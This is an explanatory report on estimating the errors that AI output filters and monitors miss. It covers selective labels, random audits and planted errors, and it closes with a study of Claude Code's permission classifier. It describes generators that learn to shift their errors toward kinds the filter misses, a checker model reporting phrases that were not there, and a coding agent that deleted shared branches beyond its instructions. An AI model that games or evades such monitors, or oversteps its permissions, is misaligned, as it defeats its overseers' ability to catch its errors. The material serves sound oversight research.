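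Jones and colleagues had better results when they trained the model to reduce its loss on whichever group it performed worst on. Accuracy then became more even across groups, and stricter thresholds improved accuracy on the worst groups too. The same training might work for a separate discriminator, but it requires group labels, so someone has to think of the groups beforehand.

That is impossible for cases nobody anticipated. Duarte and colleagues built a classifier to detect AI-written peer reviews, and it recognised far fewer of them when they came from models outside its training data. An operator who switches to a new generator could see a similar drop.

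### How retraining can leave a blind spot in place

Repeatedly retraining the discriminator on new labels is a limited remedy because, in most filters, those labels come only from outputs that people checked. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*. *The Selective Labels Problem* illustrates it with bail decisions, where a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the core difficulty as having to evaluate a new system with data collected under the old one. In medicine, where only some patients get the definitive test, the problem has long been known as verification bias, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026).

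Suppose a generator that writes legal summaries sometimes cites rulings that a higher court has overturned, and the discriminator scores these summaries as safe.

1. The discriminator flags 500 of 10,000 summaries. None of them cites an overturned ruling.
2. Reviewers label those 500 as right or wrong. The other 9,500 get no label.
3. The operator retrains the discriminator on the 500 labels. With no examples of overturned rulings, it has nothing to learn about them from.
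4. The new version gets better at ranking the kinds of error it already caught, and these fill the next 500 places.
5. The operator tests the new version on labelled summaries and finds that recall has improved.

The cycle can then repeat indefinitely. Counting the 9,500 unflagged summaries as correct would make things worse, because the discriminator would learn to accept summaries that cite an overturned ruling.

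Statisticians can often correct for uneven sampling by giving more weight to cases that were less likely to get a label. For example, an output with a 10% chance of review counts ten times. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that such corrections assume every kind of case has some chance of getting a label, which is rarely reasonable here. If a kind of case has no chance of review, there are no labeled examples of it to weight, and the model can only extrapolate from other cases.

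Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, simulated an insurer that investigates one claim at a time and updates its fraud model after each. Two features of a claim, each between 0 and 1, affected the chance of fraud, and both had a true weight of 1. The insurer initially believed the weights were 2 and 1, respectively.

When the insurer always investigated the most suspicious claim, both features of that claim were at their maximum. Investigating these claims reveals only the sum of the two weights, so 1.5 and 0.5 fit the results as well as 1 and 1. After 1,000 investigations, the estimates had settled on wrong values. When the insurer chose claims at random, but with a higher chance of choosing more suspicious ones, the estimates settled on the true weights.

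The simulation shows that more labels don't help if they all come from the same kind of case. It is deliberately simple, though, and real outputs vary too much for a filter to check the same case a thousand times.

### What random checks cost

The usual remedy, called *exploration*, is to send some outputs to reviewers regardless of their scores. The amount of reviewing it requires depends on how common errors are.

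The IRS, the United States tax agency, has audited random samples of tax returns for years. It examines about 15,000 randomly chosen returns a year, with the sample divided by income and type of return, according to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022). It trains one of its main scoring formulas on these audits rather than on audits the formula selected, which avoids the selective labels problem.

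Henderson and colleagues used the random audits from 2006 to 2014 to test other ways of choosing returns. Each method could pick 600 returns a year from a pool of more than 10,000.

| How the method chose returns | Underpaid tax found | Audits that found less than $200 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 36.5% |
| Mostly highest predicted, some at random | $41.3 million | 38.3% |
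| All at random | $12.7 million | 53.1% |

Selecting some cases at random reduced the amount by about 5%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. It also cut the error in the model's estimate of underpayment across all taxpayers from 16.4% to 6.1%.

The method with no deliberate exploration found the most money, which is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the selective labels problem. Henderson and colleagues suggest that it explored by accident, because tax returns vary a lot and the model's predictions were often wrong, but they warn that this may not be enough in a larger population. Every method also started with two years of random audits. Adding the non-random audits to the training data helped, so an operator should keep the labels from flagged outputs for training.

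Exploration takes many more reviews to find each error when errors are rare. Nearly half of the random tax audits found at least $200, but only 1.3% of the unflagged outputs in the running example are wrong. If the operator moves 50 of the 500 reviews to random unflagged outputs, reviewers will find less than one escaped error per batch on average. They will also miss up to about 18 errors in the flagged outputs they no longer review, probably fewer if the operator drops the lowest-ranked ones. Collecting 100 examples of escaped errors would take about 7,900 random reviews, or 158 batches.

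A more targeted search might need fewer checks. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* proposes grouping cases with similar features and confidence, sampling from every group, and then checking more cases in the groups where errors turn up. This should work well if escaped errors cluster, as the overturned rulings would, and less well if they are scattered.

The amount of exploration can also change over time. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) studies decisions where only one choice reveals the outcome, such as granting a loan. In the simplest case, the best policy starts with a generous threshold and becomes stricter as labels accumulate. For a filter, this suggests reviewing more outputs at the start and again whenever the generator changes, since old labels may be of little use for predicting the new version's mistakes.

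### When the discriminator becomes a target

If the operator trains the generator on the discriminator's scores, the generator's errors come to depend on what the discriminator can detect. An error that the discriminator misses gets the same reward as a correct output, so training can remove only the detectable errors, or even replace detectable errors with ones the discriminator misses.

Suppose 10% of a generator's outputs are wrong, and the discriminator misses 20% of these errors and wrongly flags 5% of the correct outputs. The table shows what happens to 1,000 outputs if training shifts the errors towards kinds the discriminator misses 80% of the time. In the last column, training also halves the number of errors.

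| | Before training | Errors shift | Errors shift and halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Wrong outputs flagged | 80 | 20 | 10 |
| Wrong outputs passed | 20 | 80 | 40 |
| Correct outputs passed | 855 | 855 | about 903 |
| Wrong share of passed outputs | 2.3% | 8.6% | 4.2% |

In the middle column, the generator is no better than before, but the discriminator flags only a quarter as many errors. The last column would be even easier to misread, because the generator has improved and flagged errors have fallen from 80 to 10, yet twice as many errors now get through. The miss rates here are assumptions, and real training might shift the errors less.

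The same pressure can arise without training. An operator who tries ten prompts and keeps the one with the fewest flags is also selecting for errors that the discriminator misses. A similar problem arises when a model revises its work until a checker approves it. Jin and colleagues had models revise their answers over five rounds, using the models' own verdicts as feedback. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end even though the model approved them, and only 1.5% to 5.9% ended up correct.

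### Diverse, retrained and held-out discriminators

One reply is to use several discriminators, so that an error which escapes one has to escape the others too. If two discriminators each miss 40% of errors independently, both miss only 16%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.2, the figure is

0.4² + 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.6 ≈ 0.21, or 21%

That is still a large improvement on 40%, although two separate lists of 500 flags could require up to 1,000 reviews.

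The gain shrinks as the operator adds more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten AI judges compared pairs of answers, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.206. The standard formula for the number of independent judges they are worth is

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

which gives about 3.5 for the ten judges. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be worth fewer than five. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that its panel was worth only about 2.2 independent votes and that going beyond five judges brought almost no benefit.

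Running a different model seems to help more than running the same one again. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two sessions with the same model shared 52% to 62% of the problems they reported, while sessions with different models shared 37% to 46%. Giving the same model a different context made no clear difference. The paper treats these figures as descriptive, since models that report different numbers of problems will also overlap less.

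Which errors escape also depends on how the operator combines the discriminators. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. But on 98.4% of questions at least one model was right, so on at least 83% of the best model's errors, some other model had the correct answer. A filter could catch most of those errors by flagging every answer where any other model answers differently. However, weak models would also differ on many correct answers, and reviewers would have to check those too.

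Diversity among evaluators is less dependable once the generator trains against the whole group. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that groups of reward models were harder to exploit than single ones, especially when the members were initially trained separately. Some faults still got through because every member made similar errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on the combined scores of several evaluators kept earning more reward while its accuracy on mathematics problems fell. Disagreement within the group is not a reliable warning either. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that disagreement reveals errors specific to one judge but not those that all of them share.

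Retraining the discriminator helps if the new labels include the errors it has started to miss, so the operator still needs random checks to find them. At 50 random reviews per batch, collecting enough examples may take months. If the generator then trains against the new discriminator, its errors can shift again.

The operator can also keep one discriminator out of training and use it only to check the result. Eisenstein and colleagues give a reason to expect this to work. They found that, beyond a certain point, training against one reward model stopped improving the score from another, even though both had learned from the same data.

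In the example where the generator's errors shifted but did not become rarer, suppose a held-out discriminator has the same error rates as the first one originally had, and its mistakes are independent. Before the generator is trained, the held-out discriminator would flag about 59 of the 875 outputs that the first one passed. If it still misses only 20% of errors after the training, it will flag about 107 of 935, a clear sign that something has changed. But if it, like the first, misses 80% of the new errors, it will flag about 59 again, and the operator will see nothing unusual. A held-out discriminator should therefore differ from the first as much as possible, for example by using another company's model or looking up sources. It also stops being held out once the operator uses its score to choose between versions of the generator.

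## Measuring the errors nobody was shown

A filter's review records give its precision, which is 36% in the running example, but not its recall, because nobody has checked the other 9,500 outputs.

Estimates that use only the reviewed outputs can be far off, even if reviewers recognise every error they see. All 180 known errors had a flag, so recall appears to be 100% when it is 60%. The generator appears to be wrong 36% of the time when the true figure is 3%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for what the checked cases establish without assumptions about the rest. Here the formula gives a range of 180 to 9,680 wrong outputs.

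### Verification bias in medicine

The same problem, verification bias, is common in medicine because doctors rarely biopsy patients whose screening test was normal. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found this bias in 54% of 112 studies in major journals.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example in which 500 patients have a scan for cancer.

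| | Abnormal scan | Normal scan |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 400 |
| Patients who had a biopsy | 75 | 40 |
| Biopsies that found cancer | 50 | 5 |
| Estimated cancers among all patients | 67 | 50 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, which suggests a recall of 91%. But only a tenth of the patients with normal scans had a biopsy, so the 5 cancers found among them represent about 50. The corrected recall is 67 of 117, or 57%.

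This correction, which Begg and Greenes published in 1983, assumes that only the scan result affected who had a biopsy. If doctors also chose patients with worrying symptoms, cancer would be more common among the 40 than among the other 360, and the correction would overstate the number of missed cancers.

The correction is also very sensitive to chance. If the 40 biopsies had found 2 cancers instead of 5, the corrected recall would be 77%, rising to 87% with 1 cancer and 100% with none. Cronin and Vickers found a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected recall of 100% because it had found no missed cases. A single missed case would have lowered the figure to 70%.

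### Elusion tests in lawsuits

An operator can avoid verification bias by checking a random sample of outputs, called an *audit sample*, regardless of the flags. Drawing this sample from the unflagged outputs is most efficient, since reviewers see the flagged ones anyway.

American lawyers have long done something similar. In a lawsuit, each side has to hand over relevant documents, and there can be millions to search. The documents that a search or review sets aside as irrelevant are called the *null set*, and *elusion* is the share of them that are actually relevant. Elusion is the same measure as the residual error rate, with relevant documents in place of wrong outputs.

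In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* (2018), a case about the price of a prescription drug, the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois ordered the parties to check a random sample of the null set, the documents that a keyword search had not returned. The drug company objected to the cost but gave no evidence of it. The court noted that lawyers already commonly ran such checks before they began using machine learning to choose documents.

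The order required a confidence level of 95% and a margin of error of 2%. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticizes this phrase as a roundabout way of asking for a random sample of 2,400. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on the number 2,399 among lawyers who do this work. The 2% margin applies to the worst case, in which half of the null set is relevant. It is of little use in a search for rare documents, because 2% of a null set of 600,000 is 12,000 documents.

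#### A low rate that hid most of the documents

*Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC* (2023) reports an elusion test from a patent case. Its author, Philip Favro, was the special master, an outside expert the court appointed to settle a dispute about emails. Deal Genius had run keyword searches and handed over 54 documents. It then checked 2,397 documents from the null set and found 2 relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%.

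The null set had 662,502 documents by the time of the ruling, so Favro estimated that about 530 relevant ones remained. If the 54 relevant documents were all the searches had found, their recall was about 9%. The estimate of 530 is also very uncertain because the sample contained only two relevant documents, and the true number could easily be from about 70 to 2,000.

A later search with one more set of keywords found 28 relevant documents, none of which had been in the sample. Favro took this as a reason to doubt the elusion test, but it is weak evidence because a random sample of that size had only about an 11% chance of including any of the 28. He still seems right to have ordered a further search, since the sample had already suggested that hundreds of relevant documents remained. Random samples are good for estimating how many errors escaped, but a targeted search is usually better for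 finding them.

#### Repeating a test until it passes

An audit becomes misleading if the operator repeats it until the result is good. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, analyse a common rule in legal review of stopping as soon as a sample suggests that recall has reached the target. Reviewers who follow this rule check the estimate repeatedly, so they tend to stop when it happens to be too high. In the paper's simplest example, with a target of 50% and ten relevant documents in the sample, the true recall at the stopping point averages about 45%.

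The same can happen with an output filter. In the running example, the filter misses 120 errors, but a random audit of 100 unflagged outputs has a 28% chance of finding none of them. An operator who makes a minor change after each bad result and audits again has an 81% chance of at least one clean audit in five attempts.

### How many checks a bound requires

If a share p of the unflagged outputs is wrong, the chance that n random checks find no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving for p gives a simple rule:

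upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If one check finds an error, the bound rises to about 4.7 ÷ n. The table shows how much work an audit that finds no errors takes at six minutes per check.

| Error rate to rule out | Checks, all clean | Reviewer time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 3 hours |
| 1% | 300 | 30 hours |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 300 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 30,000 hours |

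Most operators can't do as many checks as the last row requires. In the running example, 300,000 checks would mean reading every unflagged output in about 32 batches, which would defeat the purpose of the filter. The generator would also have to stay the same throughout. Random audits can show that ordinary mistakes are uncommon, but they can't show this for disasters such as an AI agent deleting a company's data, where the rate in the last row may be the one that matters.

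A small audit that finds no errors is easy to overrate. Babaeipour, Charest and Wright (2026), in *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, tested AI systems that extract information from clinical trial plans. To get reference answers to compare the systems with, they had GPT-5 settle each answer from three candidates and give its confidence. People then checked the 40 answers with the lowest confidence and confirmed 35. They also checked 24 of the other answers, chosen at random, and confirmed them all.

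Babaeipour and colleagues conclude that their answers are about as accurate as those from a fully manual process in which two people work independently. The 24 checks are weak evidence for this, because the error rate among the unflagged answers could still be nearly 12%, almost as high as the 12.5% found among the low-confidence ones. If the five errors had fallen at random among the 64 answers that people checked, there would be a 9% chance of all five landing in the low-confidence group, so the confidence score may not have helped to find errors.

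#### When the audit does find errors

Suppose the operator in the running example spends 30 hours checking a random 300 of the 9,500 unflagged outputs and finds 4 errors. The best estimate is that the filter missed 4 ÷ 300 × 9,500, or about 127, errors, which is close to the true 120. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35 to 320. With 180 errors among the flagged outputs, recall could be anywhere from 36% to 84%, which is too wide a range to tell whether the filter is good or poor.

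The precision of the estimate depends much more on the number of errors found than on the number of checks. When errors are rare, the estimate is typically off by roughly 1 ÷ √k of its value, where k is the number of errors found. That is 50% with four errors and 10% with a hundred. To halve the uncertainty, the operator has to check four times as many outputs.

Selective prediction's guarantees come from calibration data, which is also a random sample of labelled cases, so they have the same limits. Auditing current outputs at least shows whether a guarantee still holds.

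### Choosing which outputs to audit

An operator can get more from 300 checks by using the discriminator's scores to divide the unflagged outputs into groups, or *strata*. Reviewers check a random sample from each group, and the operator multiplies each group's error rate by the group's size and adds up the results. As Choi and colleagues point out, this works even if the scores are badly calibrated, because the operator uses them only to form the groups.

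Suppose 60 of the 120 escaped errors are among the 500 unflagged outputs with the most doubtful scores, and the other 60 are spread over the remaining 9,000. The table compares three ways of dividing the 300 checks.

| Method | Checks on the doubtful 500 | Checks on the other 9,000 | Typical error in the estimate of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random sample | about 16 | about 284 | 60 |
| Best division | 54 | 246 | 51 |
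| Mostly doubtful outputs | 200 | 100 | 73 |

The best division, known as Neyman allocation, sets the number of checks in each group in proportion to

group size × √(error rate × (1 − error rate))

It needs about 30% fewer checks than a plain random sample for the same precision. The third method would find the most errors, about 25 compared with fewer than 10 for either of the others, but it gives the worst estimate. Each of its checks in the large group stands for 90 outputs, so a single error there adds 90 to the estimate. The same problem affects any weighted sample in which some outputs have only a small chance of selection, even when that chance varies smoothly with the score.

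Choi and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.5's answers to about 8,000 exam questions, of which 80.5% were correct. They grouped the answers by the model's stated confidence and simulated 5,000 audits of 200 answers each. The estimated accuracy was typically off by 4.56 percentage points when each group got the same number of checks, 2.46 when checks were in proportion to group size, and 2.41 with the best division of checks.

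The comparison didn't include a plain random sample, but the standard formula gives an error of about 2.8 points for one. Relative to that, grouping the answers saved roughly a fifth of the checks when the operator divided the checks sensibly among the groups, but did much worse when every group got an equal share.

An operator can't know in advance how best to divide the checks among groups, because that depends on the error rates the audit is supposed to measure. Choi and colleagues suggest first checking ten outputs from each group and using the results to divide the remaining checks. This won't help much when errors are rare. If 1.3% of outputs are wrong, ten checks will find no errors 88% of the time, so most groups will look the same.

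A larger pilot can mislead too. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) uses a pilot to decide whether further checks should go to records that an AI labelled positive or to those it didn't. The checks are meant to remove the bias that wrong labels cause in a later statistical analysis. In one test with artificial data, missed cases caused 12% of the bias. A pilot of 400 records contained only 4 missed cases, and the resulting estimate was 45%. With 1,500 records, the estimate was 21%.

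Grouping by score also does little to help reviewers find confident errors. If the discriminator scores these errors as safe, they are scattered through the largest group, and finding them takes about as many checks as it would without grouping.

### Planted errors

Another way to measure recall is to insert known errors among the outputs before the discriminator scores them. If it flags 60 of 100 planted errors, recall on errors of that kind is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 70%. That interval is less than half as wide as the 36% to 84% from 300 random checks, and nobody has to search for the errors.

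The operator can also use this figure to estimate escaped errors. If the 180 flagged real errors are 60% of all real errors, there are 300 in total and 120 escaped. But this assumes real errors are as easy to detect as planted ones. If the discriminator catches 80% of the planted errors because they are more obvious, the same calculation gives only 45 escaped errors, and planting more errors won't correct the underestimate.

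In *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026) used designed cases to improve 21 AI evaluators that look for problems in the output of MagicSchool, a set of AI tools for schools. False alarms had been taking up the analysts' time. The changes cut confirmed false alarms by 99% and raised precision from 0.6% to 49%, while the evaluators still caught all the designed violations.

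The gain in precision is impressive, but the test of recall is weak. Each evaluator had between 12 and 79 designed cases. Catching 12 out of 12 is still consistent with a true miss rate as high as 22%, and catching 79 out of 79 with one of almost 4%. Rohlfs and colleagues also designed every case to be unambiguous. An evaluator that now flags much less would probably miss the subtle cases first, and this test wouldn't detect that.

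Planted errors are better at exposing a complete breakdown. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026) inserted typing mistakes, reversed claims and absurd phrases into academic papers and asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them. It found 21 of 36 planted errors in the first 12 papers but only 4 of 144 in the other 48. In those 48 papers it also reported phrases that weren't there, such as "telepathic squirrel", and gave page numbers for them. Without the list of planted errors, these reports would have looked like successful audits.

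Parekh and colleagues blame the number of papers the model had to handle at once. That doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because the model found 15 of 21 errors in a batch of seven papers and almost none in batches of eight. They also acknowledge that the model had to fetch every paper from a link, so it may have failed to open them.

The model found 9 of 12 absurd phrases in the first 12 papers, but only 6 of 12 reversed claims and 6 of 12 typing mistakes. These numbers are too small to prove a difference. Parekh and colleagues also cite two larger tests from 2025 that suggest how much the kind of error matters. Lovering and colleagues had experts insert inconsistencies into long technical documents, and the best model found 64% of them. Son and colleagues used 83 published papers with real errors that led to a correction or retraction, and no model found more than 21%. The tasks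 differ in other ways, but an operator who plants errors should copy errors that escaped review in the past where possible, and treat the measured recall as optimistic.

### A second model as auditor

A second AI model could check all 9,500 unflagged outputs at little cost. Its mistakes would bias the count, but the operator can correct for them if their rates are known. For errors, the formula that Choi and colleagues use becomes

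error rate = (share the auditor flags − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose the auditor catches 90% of wrong outputs and wrongly flags 5% of correct ones. It flags 108 of the 120 escaped errors and 469 correct outputs, which together make up 6.07% of the total. The formula gives (6.07% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%) = 1.26%, which is the true error rate.

The formula is accurate only if the operator knows the false-alarm rate very precisely. It gives 229 escaped errors if the operator believes the rate is 4%, but only 8 if the operator believes it is 6%. Estimating the rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 human checks of correct outputs. If people checked 1,800 random unflagged outputs instead, they could estimate the number of escaped errors to within about 45 without using the second model.

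Choi and colleagues compared the two approaches for 56 pairs of models, with one model answering exam questions and another judging the answers. Using the judge reduced the number of human checks for only 6 of the 56 pairs. The largest saving was about 31% of checks, when GPT-5.5 judged the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when judging GPT-5.5, but using it would have required four times as many human checks as not using a judge. On a second set of questions, which included images, the judge did not reduce human checks for any pair.

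Even these results slightly overstate the judge's benefit, because they assume that the operator already has enough examples of right and wrong answers to measure the judge's error rates, and they leave out the cost of running it. However, the answers to the exam questions had far more errors than most filtered outputs, so neither approach was tested where errors are very rare.

A second model is probably more useful for choosing what people check. In the example above, people could review all 577 outputs it flagged in about 58 hours and confirm 108 escaped errors. That count would be a minimum whatever the second model's error rates are. A random sample of the other 8,923 outputs would then give a bound on the number of errors left among them. This works badly if the second model tends to miss the same errors as the discriminator, because the remaining errors would again be spread over a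 very large group.

An AI auditor's error rates may also change during a session. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) found that models checking for errors became more lenient when they could see earlier audits and repairs. The rates an operator measures in fresh sessions may therefore not apply later in a long session.

### When the auditors make mistakes

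The example so far assumes that the auditors make no mistakes. Suppose instead that they miss 20% of the errors in the outputs they review and wrongly report an error in 1% of correct outputs. In an audit of 300 unflagged outputs, they would on average find about three real errors and report about three false ones. The operator would estimate that 190 errors had escaped instead of 120.

False reports distort an audit most when errors are rare. If an auditor wrongly rejects one correct output in a thousand, an audit of 300,000 correct outputs would turn up about 300 "errors". Dealing with these takes little work, because a second person only has to check the reported errors.

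Errors that auditors miss are harder to find, because they could be in any of the outputs that passed. If auditors catch only 80% of errors, a clean audit of 300 outputs rules out error rates above 1.25% instead of above 1%. Auditors may well do worse, since people miss more errors when errors are rare, and only about one in 79 unflagged outputs in the running example is wrong. Planting errors in the audit, as in the review queue, would show roughly how many they miss.

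Choi and colleagues show that the operator can correct for auditors' mistakes with the same method used for an AI judge's mistakes, but only if the auditors' error rates are known. If they aren't, one opinion per output is generally not enough to determine the true error rate, however large the sample. The operator then needs several independent opinions on some of the outputs, or an expert's final judgment on them, which makes each check more expensive.

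### Waiting for the truth to appear

Sometimes an operator can count escaped errors without an audit, because they become obvious later. For example, a cancer that a screening programme misses will usually cause symptoms eventually. Doctors call a cancer that appears between two screenings an *interval cancer*.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that used these cancers to test AI in about 106,000 women. For half of the women, two radiologists read every mammogram. For the other half, an AI system scored each mammogram first. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist then read those with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The AI also helped radiologists find suspicious areas.

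| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial is strong evidence that the AI scores did not make screening worse. The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), and Gommers and colleagues had set 1.20 beforehand as the limit for counting AI as no worse. The trial can't show that AI reduced interval cancers, because even in a trial this large, the rates imply only about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it.

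The trial also tested a more cautious arrangement than the filter in the running example. A radiologist read every mammogram, including those with the lowest scores, so it doesn't show what would happen if those went unread.

Counting interval cancers also gives only an approximate number of misses. Some interval cancers weren't visible at the screening, and some slow-growing cancers that radiologists missed don't appear until after follow-up ends. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* followed women in Britain for 39 months after about 116,000 mammograms. It reports that the first radiologist to read each mammogram caught 43.7% of the cancers, while Google's AI system caught 54.1%. Those figures are far below the Swedish ones, probably in part because more cancers count as missed when follow-up is longer.

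*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes another bias, which arises when patients with a positive test get the best available check and the others get a weaker one, such as waiting to see whether symptoms appear. The weaker check misses some disease, so the test looks better than it is. The same would happen if an operator had experts check flagged outputs but relied on customer complaints to find errors in the rest.

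*Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on a trial in which AI picked out women with clear mammograms who seemed to be at high risk. The rate of "early detection failure" among those who then had an MRI scan was less than a fifth of the rate among those who didn't. Choosing women for MRI this way resembles using a second model to choose which unflagged outputs people check.

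Follow-up takes time and many cases. England has begun a trial of AI in breast screening that is due to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). An operator would probably replace a language model several times before a study on that scale had counted the errors the model's filter let through.

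Most AI outputs have no such follow-up. A faulty program may crash and a bad forecast will eventually prove wrong, but someone who reads a summary with a wrong conclusion may never find out. Complaints are still worth recording because each confirmed complaint reveals an escaped error that the operator can study and use as a model for planted errors. But the number of complaints is a poor guide to the number of escaped errors, because customers are least likely to notice the plausible mistakes that a discriminator also tends to miss.

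## Two filters in use: Claude Code's permission check and OpenAI's agent monitor

Anthropic and OpenAI both run discriminators on AI agents and have released figures on how well the discriminators work. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. Its filter, called auto mode, judges an action before it happens and can block it. OpenAI's monitor reads the records of the company's own coding agents after they finish and sends suspicious records to staff.

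### What Claude Code's classifier checks

Claude Code originally asked the user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93% of these requests and over time stopped paying close attention. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead. Anthropic tuned it mainly for cases where Claude is trying to help but misunderstands the consequences or goes further than the user wanted. In one such incident, Claude misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository.

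Claude Code allows many actions without sending them to the classifier: actions that only read or search, actions the user has approved in advance, and edits to files inside the project folder. Anthropic exempts these edits because users can review them in the project's version history. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. Auto mode suspends advance approvals that are broad enough to let any program run, since the riskiest commands would otherwise skip the check.

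The classifier is a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March) and works in two stages. It first gives a single yes or no, with an instruction to block when in doubt. If it decides to block, it checks the same action again and reasons before making a final decision.

At both stages, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its actions. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent couldn't argue the classifier into approving something. The drawback is that if Claude tries to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether Claude looked up the job's number or made it up.

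When the classifier blocks an action, Claude gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer way, which it usually does. Claude Code brings in the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, and it ends the session if no user is present. The third premise, that reviewers correct the errors that reach them, therefore hardly applies here, because most blocks don't reach a person. The outcome depends on whether Claude's next attempt is safe and, if it isn't, whether the classifier stops it.

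### What the March figures measure

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Safe actions blocked | Real dangerous actions missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also lets through about one in nine of the dangerous actions that the first stage caught.

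Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, most blocks can be mistakes. If one in 1,000 of the actions that reach the classifier is dangerous, then out of 10,000 actions it would block about 8 of the 10 dangerous ones and about 40 safe ones, a precision of only 17%. That is tolerable when a false alarm only makes Claude try again, but it would be irritating if each one interrupted the user. The first stage alone would raise about 850 false alarms on the same 10,000 actions.

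The number of blocks is therefore a poor measure of how much harm the filter prevents. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, included a block, and cited this as evidence that the classifier was useful. But false alarms alone could explain the figure, because at the March false-alarm rate, a session with 26 checked actions has a 10% chance of at least one.

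The miss rate is much less certain than the false-alarm rate. The filter missed 17% of 52 cases, or about nine, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. For false alarms, the interval is about 0.3% to 0.5%. Measuring a 17% miss rate to within five percentage points would take more than 200 real cases.

The 52 cases are also probably easier to catch than average. They came from sessions where an employee refused the action or where it was flagged afterwards, so they exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The same verification bias affects medical tests. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first stage, which probably lowered the measured miss rate. Anthropic calls 17% "the honest number", and it is more informative than the rate for artificial leaks, but the true miss rate may well be higher.

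In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change, and Claude tries to overwrite the shared history of the code. Another user could want exactly that command. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

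So the first premise holds much better for the danger of an action than for the user's consent to it. The second premise, about ranking, matters less here than in the running example because there is no fixed number of reviews, so Anthropic can set the threshold according to how many false alarms it is willing to accept.

### People and the classifier on the same commands

A 17% miss rate would be an improvement if people missed more. To measure how often people miss dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. Once in each session, Anthropic replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not that it was about permission requests.

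The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers refused. The remaining counts in this table can be calculated from those figures.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
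| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

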